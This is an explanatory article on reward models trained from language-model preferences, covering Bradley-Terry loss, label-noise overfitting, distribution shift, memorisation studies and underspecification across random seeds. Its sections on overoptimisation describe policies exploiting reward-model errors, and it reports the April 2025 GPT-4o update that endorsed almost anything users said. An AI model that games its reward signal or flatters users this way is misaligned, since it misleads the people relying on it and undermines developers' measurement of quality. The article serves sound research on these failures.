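# Overfitting and out-of-distribution failure in reward models fine-tuned from language models

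## What is a reward classifier, and in what ways can it fail?

A reward model, or reward classifier, is a language model that developers have modified and retrained to output a number instead of text. It takes in a prompt, such as a question or an article to summarise, and one candidate answer, and the number estimates how highly people would rate that answer. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply, but people can usually tell which of two replies they prefer. Their judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and training a language model to write better answers takes far more of them than a team of labellers could supply. So developers train a reward model on a limited set of human labels and use its scores in place of further human judgement.

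Researchers at OpenAI developed the usual method. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained reward models on such comparisons and used the scores to train a summariser. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to many kinds of instructions to produce the InstructGPT models. The method's weakness is that a reward model learns from a fairly narrow sample of prompts and answers, and its users then apply it to prompts and answers unlike any in the sample.

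### How developers build one

An ordinary language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step computes a probability for every possible next token. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into two parts. The backbone is a large neural network that turns the text so far into a vector h of D numbers. The unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns h into a raw score for each token. A further function converts these scores into probabilities.

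To make a reward model, developers copy the network, throw away the unembedding matrix and put a scalar head in its place. The head is a single vector u, again of D numbers, and the score of answer y to prompt x is the inner product

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

where h(x, y) is the backbone's vector for the prompt and the answer together. If D is 4,096, the head adds 4,096 numbers to a network that may have billions. Stiennon and colleagues gave the head random starting values, so before training the scores mean nothing. Fine-tuning on the labels then adjusts the head and the backbone together. Both OpenAI teams began from a model that they had already fine-tuned on human-written examples of the task, which gave the backbone some acquaintance with the kind of text it would have to score.

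The finished reward model is a separate network from the policy, the language model whose answers it scores. The two can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters with policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model of 175 billion could be unstable. Other designs include implicit reward models, which take the score from the probability that a language model gives to the answer, and generative reward models, which take it from a verdict that a language model writes. Because the reward model is separate from the policy, it usually stays as it was when its own training ended, while the policy changes as it trains.

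### Training on pairs and on single answers

Most labels come as preference pairs. A labeller reads a prompt and two answers, then marks the better one as the chosen answer, y⁺, and the other as the rejected answer, y⁻. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having labellers rank four to nine answers at a time, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

The usual loss for such data comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It treats the difference between the two scores, the margin, as the log odds that a labeller prefers the chosen answer:

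P(y⁺ preferred) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The loss on the pair is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, and training lowers its average over all pairs. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The margin is 1.5, the sigmoid σ turns this into a probability of 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the labeller had picked the other answer, the margin would be −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The loss shrinks as the margin widens but never reaches zero (a margin of 5 still leaves 0.007). Training can therefore always lower it a little by widening the margin on a pair that is already in the right order, which matters a good deal for overfitting.

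Other labels attach to a single answer. A labeller may mark whether a reply is toxic, or whether a summary agrees with its source. For such pointwise data the sigmoid of the score itself serves as the probability of a "yes", and the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of a two-class classifier:

loss = −[t log σ(r(x, y)) + (1 − t) log(1 − σ(r(x, y)))]

with t = 1 for a "yes" label and t = 0 for a "no". Take the same two scores, and suppose the labels are "acceptable" for the answer at 2.0 and "unacceptable" for the answer at 0.5. The losses are 0.13 and 0.97. The order is right, yet the second loss is heavy, because a score of 0.5 amounts to a 62% probability of "acceptable". Under pointwise training, zero has a fixed meaning: even odds.

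Under pairwise training it has none. Add to every score some quantity C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The margin becomes

[r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

and C(x) has dropped out. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give exactly the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out, the pairwise loss therefore does not settle on one reward model; it settles at best on a whole family of them, one for each choice of C(x). A score of 3 for an answer about tax law and a score of 1 for a poem are no ground for thinking the tax answer better.

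After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. But each shift is a single constant for all prompts, so C(x) can still vary from one prompt to the next. Eisenstein and colleagues, who wanted to combine several reward models' scores for the same answer, added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. In the worked example, the penalty is zero when the scores are 0.75 and −0.75, which keeps the margin at 1.5. The penalty pulls separately trained models towards a common offset, but it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, because it centres a pair's scores on zero whether both answers are excellent or dreadful.

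### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays fixed and produces n answers to a prompt, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use reward models to filter answers, for instance to select high-scoring ones as examples for further training.

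The constant C(x) is harmless in best-of-n, where all the candidates answer the same prompt. In principle it is also harmless in reinforcement learning, because it adds the same amount to the reward of every possible answer to a prompt. But if a filter applies one fixed cut-off to a pairwise reward model's scores across all prompts, it may keep mediocre answers to prompts with a high C(x) and discard good answers to prompts with a low C(x).

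Both reinforcement learning and best-of-n move the policy's answers away from those of the model it started from, and researchers measure the distance with the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For a policy π and a starting model π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over answers y drawn from π

The KL divergence of the policy from the starting model is zero when the two give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model seldom gave. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a multiple of it from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues used this penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers from straying too far from those the reward model was trained on.

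For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Let u be the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For one random sample u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n samples falls below a level τ only if all n do, which has probability τⁿ, so its u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since the average of log u works out at −1/n, the result is

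log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 1.84 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went up to n = 60,000, where it is still only about 10 nats.

They and Stiennon and colleagues treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that u varies continuously, which is false when the same answer can turn up twice. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-2 returns the better answer three times in four, so the true divergence is 0.13, while the formula gives 0.19. As n grows, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is an upper limit on the probability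 of any single answer. For paragraphs of free text, δ is usually tiny and the formula is accurate enough, but for one-word answers it can be far off.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain in score.

### Overfitting, unfamiliar data and overoptimisation

The standard measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of preference pairs not used in training for which it gives the higher score to the answer people chose. Guessing gives 50%. In practice, the most a model can reach is well below 100% because people disagree about which answer is better. The labellers in Ouyang et al. agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

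A reward model overfits when it fits its training labels in ways that do not carry over to unseen data, even data from the same source. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, their reward model overfit in a single pass, because each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

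Poor generalisation to out-of-distribution (OOD) data is a different failure, and it can affect even a reward model that does well on held-out pairs from its training source. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a public reward model on the Reddit summaries. Its accuracy was 72.3% in English, but averaged 64.4% after the posts and summaries were machine-translated into French, Spanish or German. Some of that loss may come from the translations, which can blur the difference between a good summary and a worse one, but the reward model had seen the task before and only the language was new. When training labels don't determine behaviour on new data, equally accurate reward models may also fail there in different ways, a problem called underspecification.

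Overoptimisation requires something that searches for high scores. Gao and colleagues define it as optimising against a learned reward model until the true objective suffers. To measure this, they used a large reward model in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. Smaller models trained on its labels supplied the proxy reward that the policy optimised. As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same effect with human judges. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with enough optimisation the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labellers' preferences.

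This can also happen in a product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version endorsed almost anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, based partly on OpenAI's own account, traces the fault to a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During reinforcement learning, this signal outweighed the main rewards, while the offline tests still looked good.

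Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting by what the two diverging numbers measure. In overfitting, training accuracy and held-out accuracy measure the same task on different data. In overoptimisation, the policy does get better at raising the score, for example with long, confident answers or rare tokens that happen to score well, but the score is an imperfect measure of what was wanted. Lambert concludes that overoptimisation is a problem of measurement, not generalisation, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues tie it to distribution shift. His distinction holds for the policy but is less clear-cut for the reward model, because a high score for a string of rare tokens is also a misjudgement of an answer unlike those in its training data.

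### Prompt shift and response shift

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways data can be unfamiliar. In prompt shift, the prompts come from a different distribution than in training. In response shift, the prompts are of the same kind, but the answers come from a different source. To test prompt shift, they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which the same group of labellers had judged. For response shift, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, and had a different language model, Llama 3 8B, write new answers. Testing on a wholly separate dataset usually mixes the two shifts, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which one caused it.

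LeVine and colleagues separated the effects of changing the prompt and changing the response by translating one at a time. Translating only the posts lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 70.3%, while translating only the summaries lowered it to 65.7%. This result comes from one reward model on one task, but the direction makes sense because both answers in a pair share the prompt, and the label depends on how the answers differ.

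Prompt shift occurs when users ask about things that the labelled data did not cover. Response shift can occur even if the prompts stay the same, because reinforcement learning changes the policy's answers and the reward model must then score text that its labellers never saw. A KL penalty limits how far those answers drift from the starting model's, but it does not address prompt shift, because it only compares the two models' answers to the same prompt. It also does not guarantee that the policy's answers resemble the labelled ones at the start of training. As Eisenstein and colleagues note, the labelled answers generally did not come from the policy's starting model, so the reward model may face response shift before training changes the policy.

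## How does a reward model overfit its labels?

Overfitting in reward models starts with the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the margin between two answers' scores widens, even once the model has ranked them in the labelled order. This would do little harm if every label were correct, but labellers usually judge each pair only once, and one person's judgement is a noisy measure of which answer people in general prefer. The loss treats careful judgements and mistakes the same way. A network with billions of parameters can nearly always find a change that moves the margin towards the label, which means scoring the worse answer higher when the label is wrong.

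### How wide the margin should be

Suppose that labellers choose the worse answer 25% of the time, whatever the pair. Write m for the score of the better answer minus the score of the worse one. If a new labeller judged the same pair, the expected loss would be

L(m) = −0.75 log σ(m) − 0.25 log σ(−m)

The slope of this curve is σ(m) − 0.75, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = 0.75, at m = ln 3, or about 1.10. The expected loss there is 0.56. No reward model can have a lower expected loss, because this loss comes entirely from the labellers' inconsistency.

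During training, however, the label on each pair stays the same. If it happens to be right, the loss on it keeps falling as the margin grows, while the expected loss on a fresh label turns upwards:

| Margin | Probability given to the better answer | Loss on a correct training label | Expected loss on a fresh label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.80 |
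| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

At a margin of 5, the model is almost certain of its preference, and each new label that contradicts it has a loss of about 5. Above a margin of roughly 2.4, the model's expected loss is higher than that of a model that gives every answer the same score.

The size of the margin does not affect accuracy, which depends only on which answer scores higher. With a margin of either 1.10 or 5, the model agrees with 75% of fresh labels. Accuracy on fresh labels falls once the model memorises the wrong labels too. In the extreme case, the model puts a margin of 5 behind every training label and reaches 100% training accuracy. On fresh labels for the same pairs, it is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), and its expected loss is 1.88. Held-out loss can therefore get worse well before held-out accuracy does, and a training accuracy near 100% is a bad sign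 when the labellers agree with one another far less often.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) flipped 25% of the labels in some of their experiments in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, because human annotators typically agree on 60–75% of pairs. But a flip rate differs from a disagreement rate, since two labellers disagree whenever exactly one of them errs. If each errs independently 25% of the time, they agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs, near the bottom of that range. Agreement of about 73%, which Ouyang and colleagues measured among their labellers, corresponds to a flip rate of about 16% and a best margin of about 1.6. The flip rate must also vary from pair to pair. It is close to zero when one answer is plainly wrong and close to a half when both are good, so the best margin is wide for some pairs and almost zero for others, and a single label isn't enough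 to tell which kind of pair it belongs to.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an extreme example of overfitting in a toy problem. Three possible answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller prefers A to either of the others with probability 0.73. The dataset compares A with B a thousand times but A with C only once. Over a thousand comparisons, A's win rate against B is close to the true probability, so the fitted margin between them is about right. With only one comparison between A and C, the loss reaches its minimum only when the margin between them is infinite. That comparison favours C with probability 0.27. When it does, overfitting leads to overoptimisation, because a policy that maximises the learned score will always choose C, whose true reward is zero.

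The same paper proves that the problem disappears when every comparison has enough labels. Preference datasets are far from meeting that condition, because nearly every pair in them is like A and C, compared only once. The toy example does exaggerate the problem, because it gives each answer an independent score. A real reward model computes all its scores through one backbone, so it can't send one answer's score to infinity without changing the scores of similar answers. This sharing restrains the model, but it also means that the effects of a wrong label can spread to answers nobody labelled. Zhu and colleagues add that systematic bias in the labels could also contribute, in addition to random noise.

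### Why reward models often get only one pass

Developers can train on the whole training set once or several times, and each run through it is called a pass or an epoch. The effect of repeated passes depends on how hard each label pushes on the margin. The push is proportional to one minus the probability that the model already gives to the label. At a margin of 1.10 in favour of the better answer, a correct label widens the margin with a force of 0.25, and a wrong label narrows it with a force of 0.75. If correct labels are three times as common as wrong ones, the two forces cancel, so 1.10 is the best margin.

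In the first pass through the data, the model sees each label once, so updates from correct labels can offset updates from wrong labels on similar pairs. In a second pass, the model sees the same wrong labels on the same texts. It can then fit each wrong label separately, using details specific to that pair, with no new labels to offset the effect.

Ouyang and colleagues trained their final reward model for one pass over about 33,000 prompts. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% hardly affected the results, but changing the number of passes affected them strongly. Several passes quickly overfit the model and visibly worsened its loss on validation data (labelled pairs kept aside to monitor training). The overfitting they saw with shuffled rankings has the same cause, since eight separate updates on one answer are much like eight passes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*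 (2025) notes that grouping a prompt's pairs and averaging their loss has a second benefit. Without the averaging, a prompt with nine ranked answers, which yields 36 pairs, would count six times as much as a prompt with four, which yields six.

Zhu and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why stopping early works. If all answers start with equal scores, then after one training step on the whole dataset, each answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the toy problem, suppose A beats B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons and C wins its single comparison, against A. Wins minus losses are then 731 − 269 − 1 = +461 for A, −462 for B and +1 for C. C's lucky win doesn't put it above A, because an answer with few comparisons cannot move far in either direction. The scores are still poor estimates, since B and C have the same true reward but end up 463 apart on this scale. A pass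 over a real dataset takes hundreds or thousands of steps, so the one-step result is more an analogy for single-pass training than a proof that it works.

Their experiments with language models used a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, but replaced the labels. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and drew each new label at random according to its Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the noise in the labels was known. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters all began to overfit after one or two passes through the data. On Reddit summaries, test accuracy did not drop much, which fits the calculation above.

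Their remedy changes the labels during training. After each pass through the data, every label becomes a weighted average of its old value and the probability the model now gives it, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 respectively in the language experiments. Suppose a label starts at 1 and the model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.6. The new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the margin that best fits it is 0.94 instead of infinity. If the model gives the labelled winner only 0.2, the new label is 0.44, which slightly favours the other answer. The method is related to label smoothing. With these softened labels, the test loss kept falling over many passes, and policies trained on the resulting reward models performed better when measured against the ground truth.

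The paper proves that if the method runs forever, it can settle only where all answers have equal scores. In practice, the researchers went back to the best checkpoint at the end of each pass, so how far training went still depended on validation data. They also chose the standard reward models by lowest validation loss before training policies on them, but those policies still overoptimised. Stopping at the right moment limits the damage to the reward model but doesn't make it safe to optimise against.

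Other researchers have trained for longer. Coste and colleagues gave each of their reward models five passes. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave three passes to each member of an ensemble of separate reward models, to get the best performance from each. They found that one pass was enough for a design that needs fewer computing resources, in which several scalar heads share a backbone. Both studies were testing ensembles, so their choices are weak evidence that extra passes help. Differences in models and labels may partly explain why Coste and colleagues trained for longer than Ouyang and colleagues. Many of the reward models in Coste et al. had only 44 million parameters, against 6 billion in Ouyang et al., and so had less capacity to memorise. Some of their labels also came from a larger reward model with no noise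 added. When labels are never wrong, the best margin has no upper limit, so a model can keep widening it without doing worse on fresh labels.

A slightly lower validation loss does not necessarily make a reward model safer to optimise against. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on noise-free labels, changing only the random seed. The one with the highest validation loss was the only one that did not lead to overoptimisation under best-of-n sampling, though five models are too few to establish a pattern. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier seen a similar mismatch in the supervised models they used as starting points for their policies. These models overfit by validation loss after one pass through the data, but human ratings of their answers kept improving over further passes.

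More recent evidence favours one pass. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models for three passes on two datasets of human preferences, and both validation loss and validation accuracy were best after the first. By the end of the third, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on one dataset and from 72% to 69% on the other. The training loss fell sharply at the start of each new pass, as would be expected if the model had memorised some of the pairs. The second and third passes therefore used more computation and made the reward model slightly worse, even on data from the same source as the training data.

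### Which labels a reward model memorises

Verhoeven and colleagues kept training past the best stopping point to find out what the models were memorising. A high score on a training pair may mean that the model memorised the label, or that it learned something general that would have given the right answer anyway. To distinguish these cases, we need to know how the model would have scored the pair if it had never trained on it.

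Their measure is counterfactual memorisation. Train many reward models on different subsets of the data, so that any given pair is in some subsets and missing from others. Then

counterfactual memorisation = average P(y⁺ preferred) when the pair is in the training data − average P(y⁺ preferred) when it is not

P is the Bradley-Terry probability, so each average is a graded form of accuracy on one pair. For example, a user might prefer a one-word reply to three careful paragraphs. If models trained on this pair give the short reply an average probability of 0.85, and models not trained on it give 0.25, the memorisation is 0.60. A second pair, with averages of 0.95 and 0.90, has a memorisation of only 0.05 because the models mostly get it right without training on it. A third pair, with averages of 0.30 and 0.25, also has a memorisation of 0.05, although the models fail on it in both conditions.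 The researchers therefore analysed the two averages separately as well as the difference.

Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets in which people talked with chatbots and judged the replies. PRISM has about 1,400 users and 57,900 preference pairs. In the first turn of each conversation, the replies came from a pool of 21 language models, and users rated every reply from 1 to 100. The English subset of Community Alignment used here has about 770 users in India and the United States and 137,000 pairs. A single model wrote all the replies, four at a time, and users picked the best. The researchers built 25 subsets of each dataset, with each pair included in 20 of them. They kept or removed all of a user's pairs together, so that a model could not learn a user's tastes from one pair and apply them to another.

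The reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original network and adjusts small matrices added to it. The trainable part had 22.5 million parameters, about 2% of the total. Earlier research suggests that models trained this way memorise less than fully fine-tuned ones of equal performance. Training for three passes over the data increases memorisation, so the absolute amount would differ in a reward model fully fine-tuned for one pass. To check whether size mattered, the researchers repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. It memorised slightly more, but the estimates for individual pairs correlated strongly with those from the smaller model, and the same features mattered most. The researchers draw no conclusion about models above 10 billion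 parameters.

Most pairs had high averages in both conditions, and strongly memorised pairs were rare. To find out what set those pairs apart, the researchers described each answer with 84 features, including length, politeness, emotion and whether it complied with the request, and added what the datasets recorded about users and source models. They then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's averages from these features, and used SHAP, a standard attribution method, to divide each prediction into contributions from each feature. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment.

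These results are associations, because nobody changed one property of an answer, such as its length, while holding everything else fixed to see whether memorisation changed. The held-out average for each pair also comes from only five models. If the probability varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over five would have a standard error of 0.09, which is larger than the memorisation of the second and third pairs in the example. Trends across tens of thousands of pairs can still be detectable despite that much noise, but the estimate for a single pair is unreliable.

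#### Easy pairs

Models that had trained on a pair of answers gave the chosen one a much higher probability when the user had rated the two far apart. For models that had not trained on the pair, the size of this gap had far less effect, and on PRISM almost none except at the extremes. The trained models were memorising pairs that people found easy. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because they think an ideal reward model would handle obvious cases by general rules and memorise only close or controversial ones.

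The label-noise calculation suggests why this happens. A model can lower its training loss most safely on easy pairs, because a similar pair with the opposite label is unlikely to appear and push the margin back. A wide margin is also correct for these pairs (ln 19, or about 2.9, if only 5% of labellers would disagree), so high probabilities on training pairs are not a fault in themselves. But they barely carried over to unseen pairs with equally large gaps, which means the models had not learned what made those choices obvious to people.

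The training loss on PRISM included the gap between a user's ratings of the two replies, in a margin term meant to separate clear-cut pairs more widely. This term may have produced part of the result. The same pattern appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss had no margin term. But users in that dataset gave no ratings, so the researchers had to estimate the gap from cases where different users judged replies to the same prompt, and only about 2% of conversations began with a shared prompt.

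#### Traces of how the data were collected

The reward models also memorised facts about the dataset that have little to do with quality. On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. This information was not in the reward models' input, but language models have recognisable styles, and the reward models had learned to score some of them higher. Their ranking of the 21 source models agreed closely with the users' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85).

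Preferring answers from usually popular models is reasonable, since better models do write better answers, but it fails when such a model gives the worse reply. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs of this kind and only moderately worse on such pairs from training, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions. When both answers came from the same source, the reward models could not use this cue and did worse even on pairs they had trained on. A reward model that relies on this cue has little basis for judging answers from a language model whose style is new to it.

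All the replies in Community Alignment came from one model, but memorisation varied between groups of users. It was high for pairs from people with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave aimed at that group. The researchers found no difference between these users and the rest in their command of English or choice of topics, and concluded that the reward models had picked up the recruitment wave through the prompts and preferences. The effects of education and recruitment wave are hard to separate because the two nearly coincide in the data. A small group with somewhat different preferences may simply have received less weight in training. Ouyang and colleagues had tested for overfitting to labellers more directly, by training on four groups of labellers and testing on a fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers the model had trained on and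 69.6% for the others, a small loss, though all the labellers came from the same pool.

#### Rules that reach too far

The third finding is that the reward models applied simple rules, such as "longer is better" and "an answer that complies is better than a refusal", most strongly to pairs they had not seen. Both rules hold for most pairs in the data. On PRISM, the features measuring length and complexity contributed more than twice as much to the held-out average as to the average after training. If the user had preferred the longer answer, the models tended to get the pair right without having trained on it, but if the user had preferred the shorter one, they tended to get it right only if they had memorised it. The pattern was the same for refusals and for answers with disclaimers.

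In a second analysis, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features instead of choosing them themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into a small number of recurring components. They trained it on the difference between the two answers in each pair and had a language model describe the components. On PRISM, pairs that the models got right in both conditions tended to have long, neutral, compliant answers. The strongly memorised pairs were those where the chosen answer was very brief, sometimes a single word. Pairs with middling probabilities in both conditions were often about political controversies, where one would expect users to disagree. The method found much less on Community Alignment, perhaps because replies from a single model differ in subtler ways.

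The reward model ends up with a crude rule and a memorised list of exceptions to it. Together these look like good judgement on the training set, but the exceptions don't help on new data, which leaves only the rule. An ordinary held-out set will not show this clearly, because the longer and more compliant answer usually wins there too. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend test sets that leave out whole groups of users or source models. Reinforcement learning can also expose the problem quickly, since a policy can always make its answers longer.

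## Why do reward models with equal test scores disagree on new data?

Two reward models can get the same score on a held-out set while following different rules, as long as no pair in that set makes the rules conflict. A toy reward model with two features shows how. It scores an answer by its correctness c and its length l:

r = a·c + b·l

Suppose that in every training pair the better answer is both more correct and longer, by 1 unit each. If the reward model gives correctness weight a and length weight b, the margin is a + b, so any two weights with the same sum produce the same margin. On a new pair where the better answer is 1 unit more correct but 1 unit shorter, the margin is a − b.

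| Weights (a, b) | Margin on training pairs | Probability given to the better answer | Margin on the new pair | Probability given to the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.50 |

No test set from the training source can distinguish these three models, however large it is, and more labels of the same kind would not help. None of the models has overfit. If labellers choose the worse answer 12% of the time, the best possible margin is 2, and all three models have the lowest expected loss any reward model could reach on new labels from this source.

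In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that perform similarly on held-out data from the training source. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. In the toy example, the labels give only one equation, a + b = 2, for the two unknowns a and b.

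In this example, the model that training produces depends on the starting weights as well as the labels. A small increase in a changes the loss on a training pair exactly as much as the same increase in b, so gradient descent always moves both weights by the same amount, and a − b never changes. A model that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while one that starts at (−1, 1) ends at (0, 2).

The backbone can have a similar effect. Suppose pretraining has made length twice as prominent as correctness in the vector h, so that r = a·c + b·(2l). If a and b start at zero, b now grows twice as fast as a, and each unit of b also has twice the effect on the score. By the time the margin reaches 2, the score is 0.4·c + 1.6·l, and the model gives the shorter, correct answer a probability of only 0.23. This is a simplification, because the backbone of a real reward model also changes during fine-tuning.

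Real preference data contain some exceptions, but they may be too few to notice. If the correct answer were the shorter one in 1% of pairs, the length-only model would score 87.3% on a very large held-out set and the correctness-only model would score 88.1%. A developer could dismiss that 0.8-point gap as noise.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong rule. In one of their examples, a skin-lesion classifier relied on surgical ink because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink predicted the label, so the most accurate model on that data had to use it. A reward model would have the same problem if its labellers preferred longer answers. Retraining with different random seeds helps to separate the two problems, because a structural fault should appear in every run, while faults from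 underspecification vary between runs.

### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues did this retraining on a large scale, pretraining five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Within a size, the five differed only in the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of web text used for pretraining. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for every combination of size and task. Two tasks used preference pairs, one for Reddit summaries and one for helpful replies in a dialogue. The third used pointwise labels to train models that judge whether a news summary agrees with its article.

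Within each group of 25, accuracy on held-out data from the training source was nearly constant, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. For the two preference tasks, the researchers also sampled answers from a policy and recorded how often two reward models gave the highest score to the same one. With 16 answers to choose from, the results were as follows:

| Task and size | Held-out accuracy (± standard deviation) | Same choice, same pretraining seed | Same choice, different pretraining seeds |
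|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

Random choices among the 16 answers would coincide about 6% of the time, so the reward models had a lot in common. Yet models from different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time in every row. Increasing model size did not solve the problem, and larger models with the same pretraining seed agreed less often than smaller ones. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since two of the answers may be almost equally good. When choosing between only two answers, models from different pretraining seeds agreed about 80% of the time.

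A second measurement shows that the disagreements went beyond near-ties. The researchers used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries, then scored the winner with the others. At 3 billion parameters, the model that picked the winner scored it 2.21 points higher than an average summary. The average gain was 1.96 points under models with the same pretraining seed and 1.68 under models with different seeds. At 220 million parameters, the three figures were 1.39, 1.32 and 1.11.

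Shared pretraining can therefore hide a reward model's errors. Suppose a developer takes the answers a reward model scores highest and rescores them with a second reward model, fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. At the largest size, the first model's scores for these answers would appear 0.25 points too high. If the second model came from a different pretraining seed, they would appear 0.53 points too high. At the two smaller sizes, a check with the same pretrained network would miss about 70% of the excess found with a different seed. Even a different seed probably leaves some errors undetected, because all the models were trained on the same preference pairs and web text. This shared training data also limits what an ensemble can correct.

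In a 2022 experiment, Bai and colleagues trained a policy with one reward model and measured the result with another. The two reward models learned from separate preference data, but their underlying language models shared pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues think the experiment may therefore have understated how much the policy exploited errors in the first reward model.

Agreement between reward models fell further as a policy trained. Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the researchers sampled five summaries for each post and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for reward models with different pretraining seeds. Underspecification predicts this drop, because the policy learns to score well on one particular reward model and moves towards answers that the labels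 provide little information about. But part of the drop could occur because a heavily trained policy may produce five very similar summaries, which are hard to rank consistently.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models fine-tuned from the same 2-billion-parameter language model on the same data. The variance between their ten scores averaged more than 4 (a standard deviation of about 2) for the better answers in RewardBench, a public set of labelled pairs for testing reward models. Some of this variance may come from the arbitrary constant C(x) in each model's scores, which does not affect how the model ranks answers, so the result is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks.

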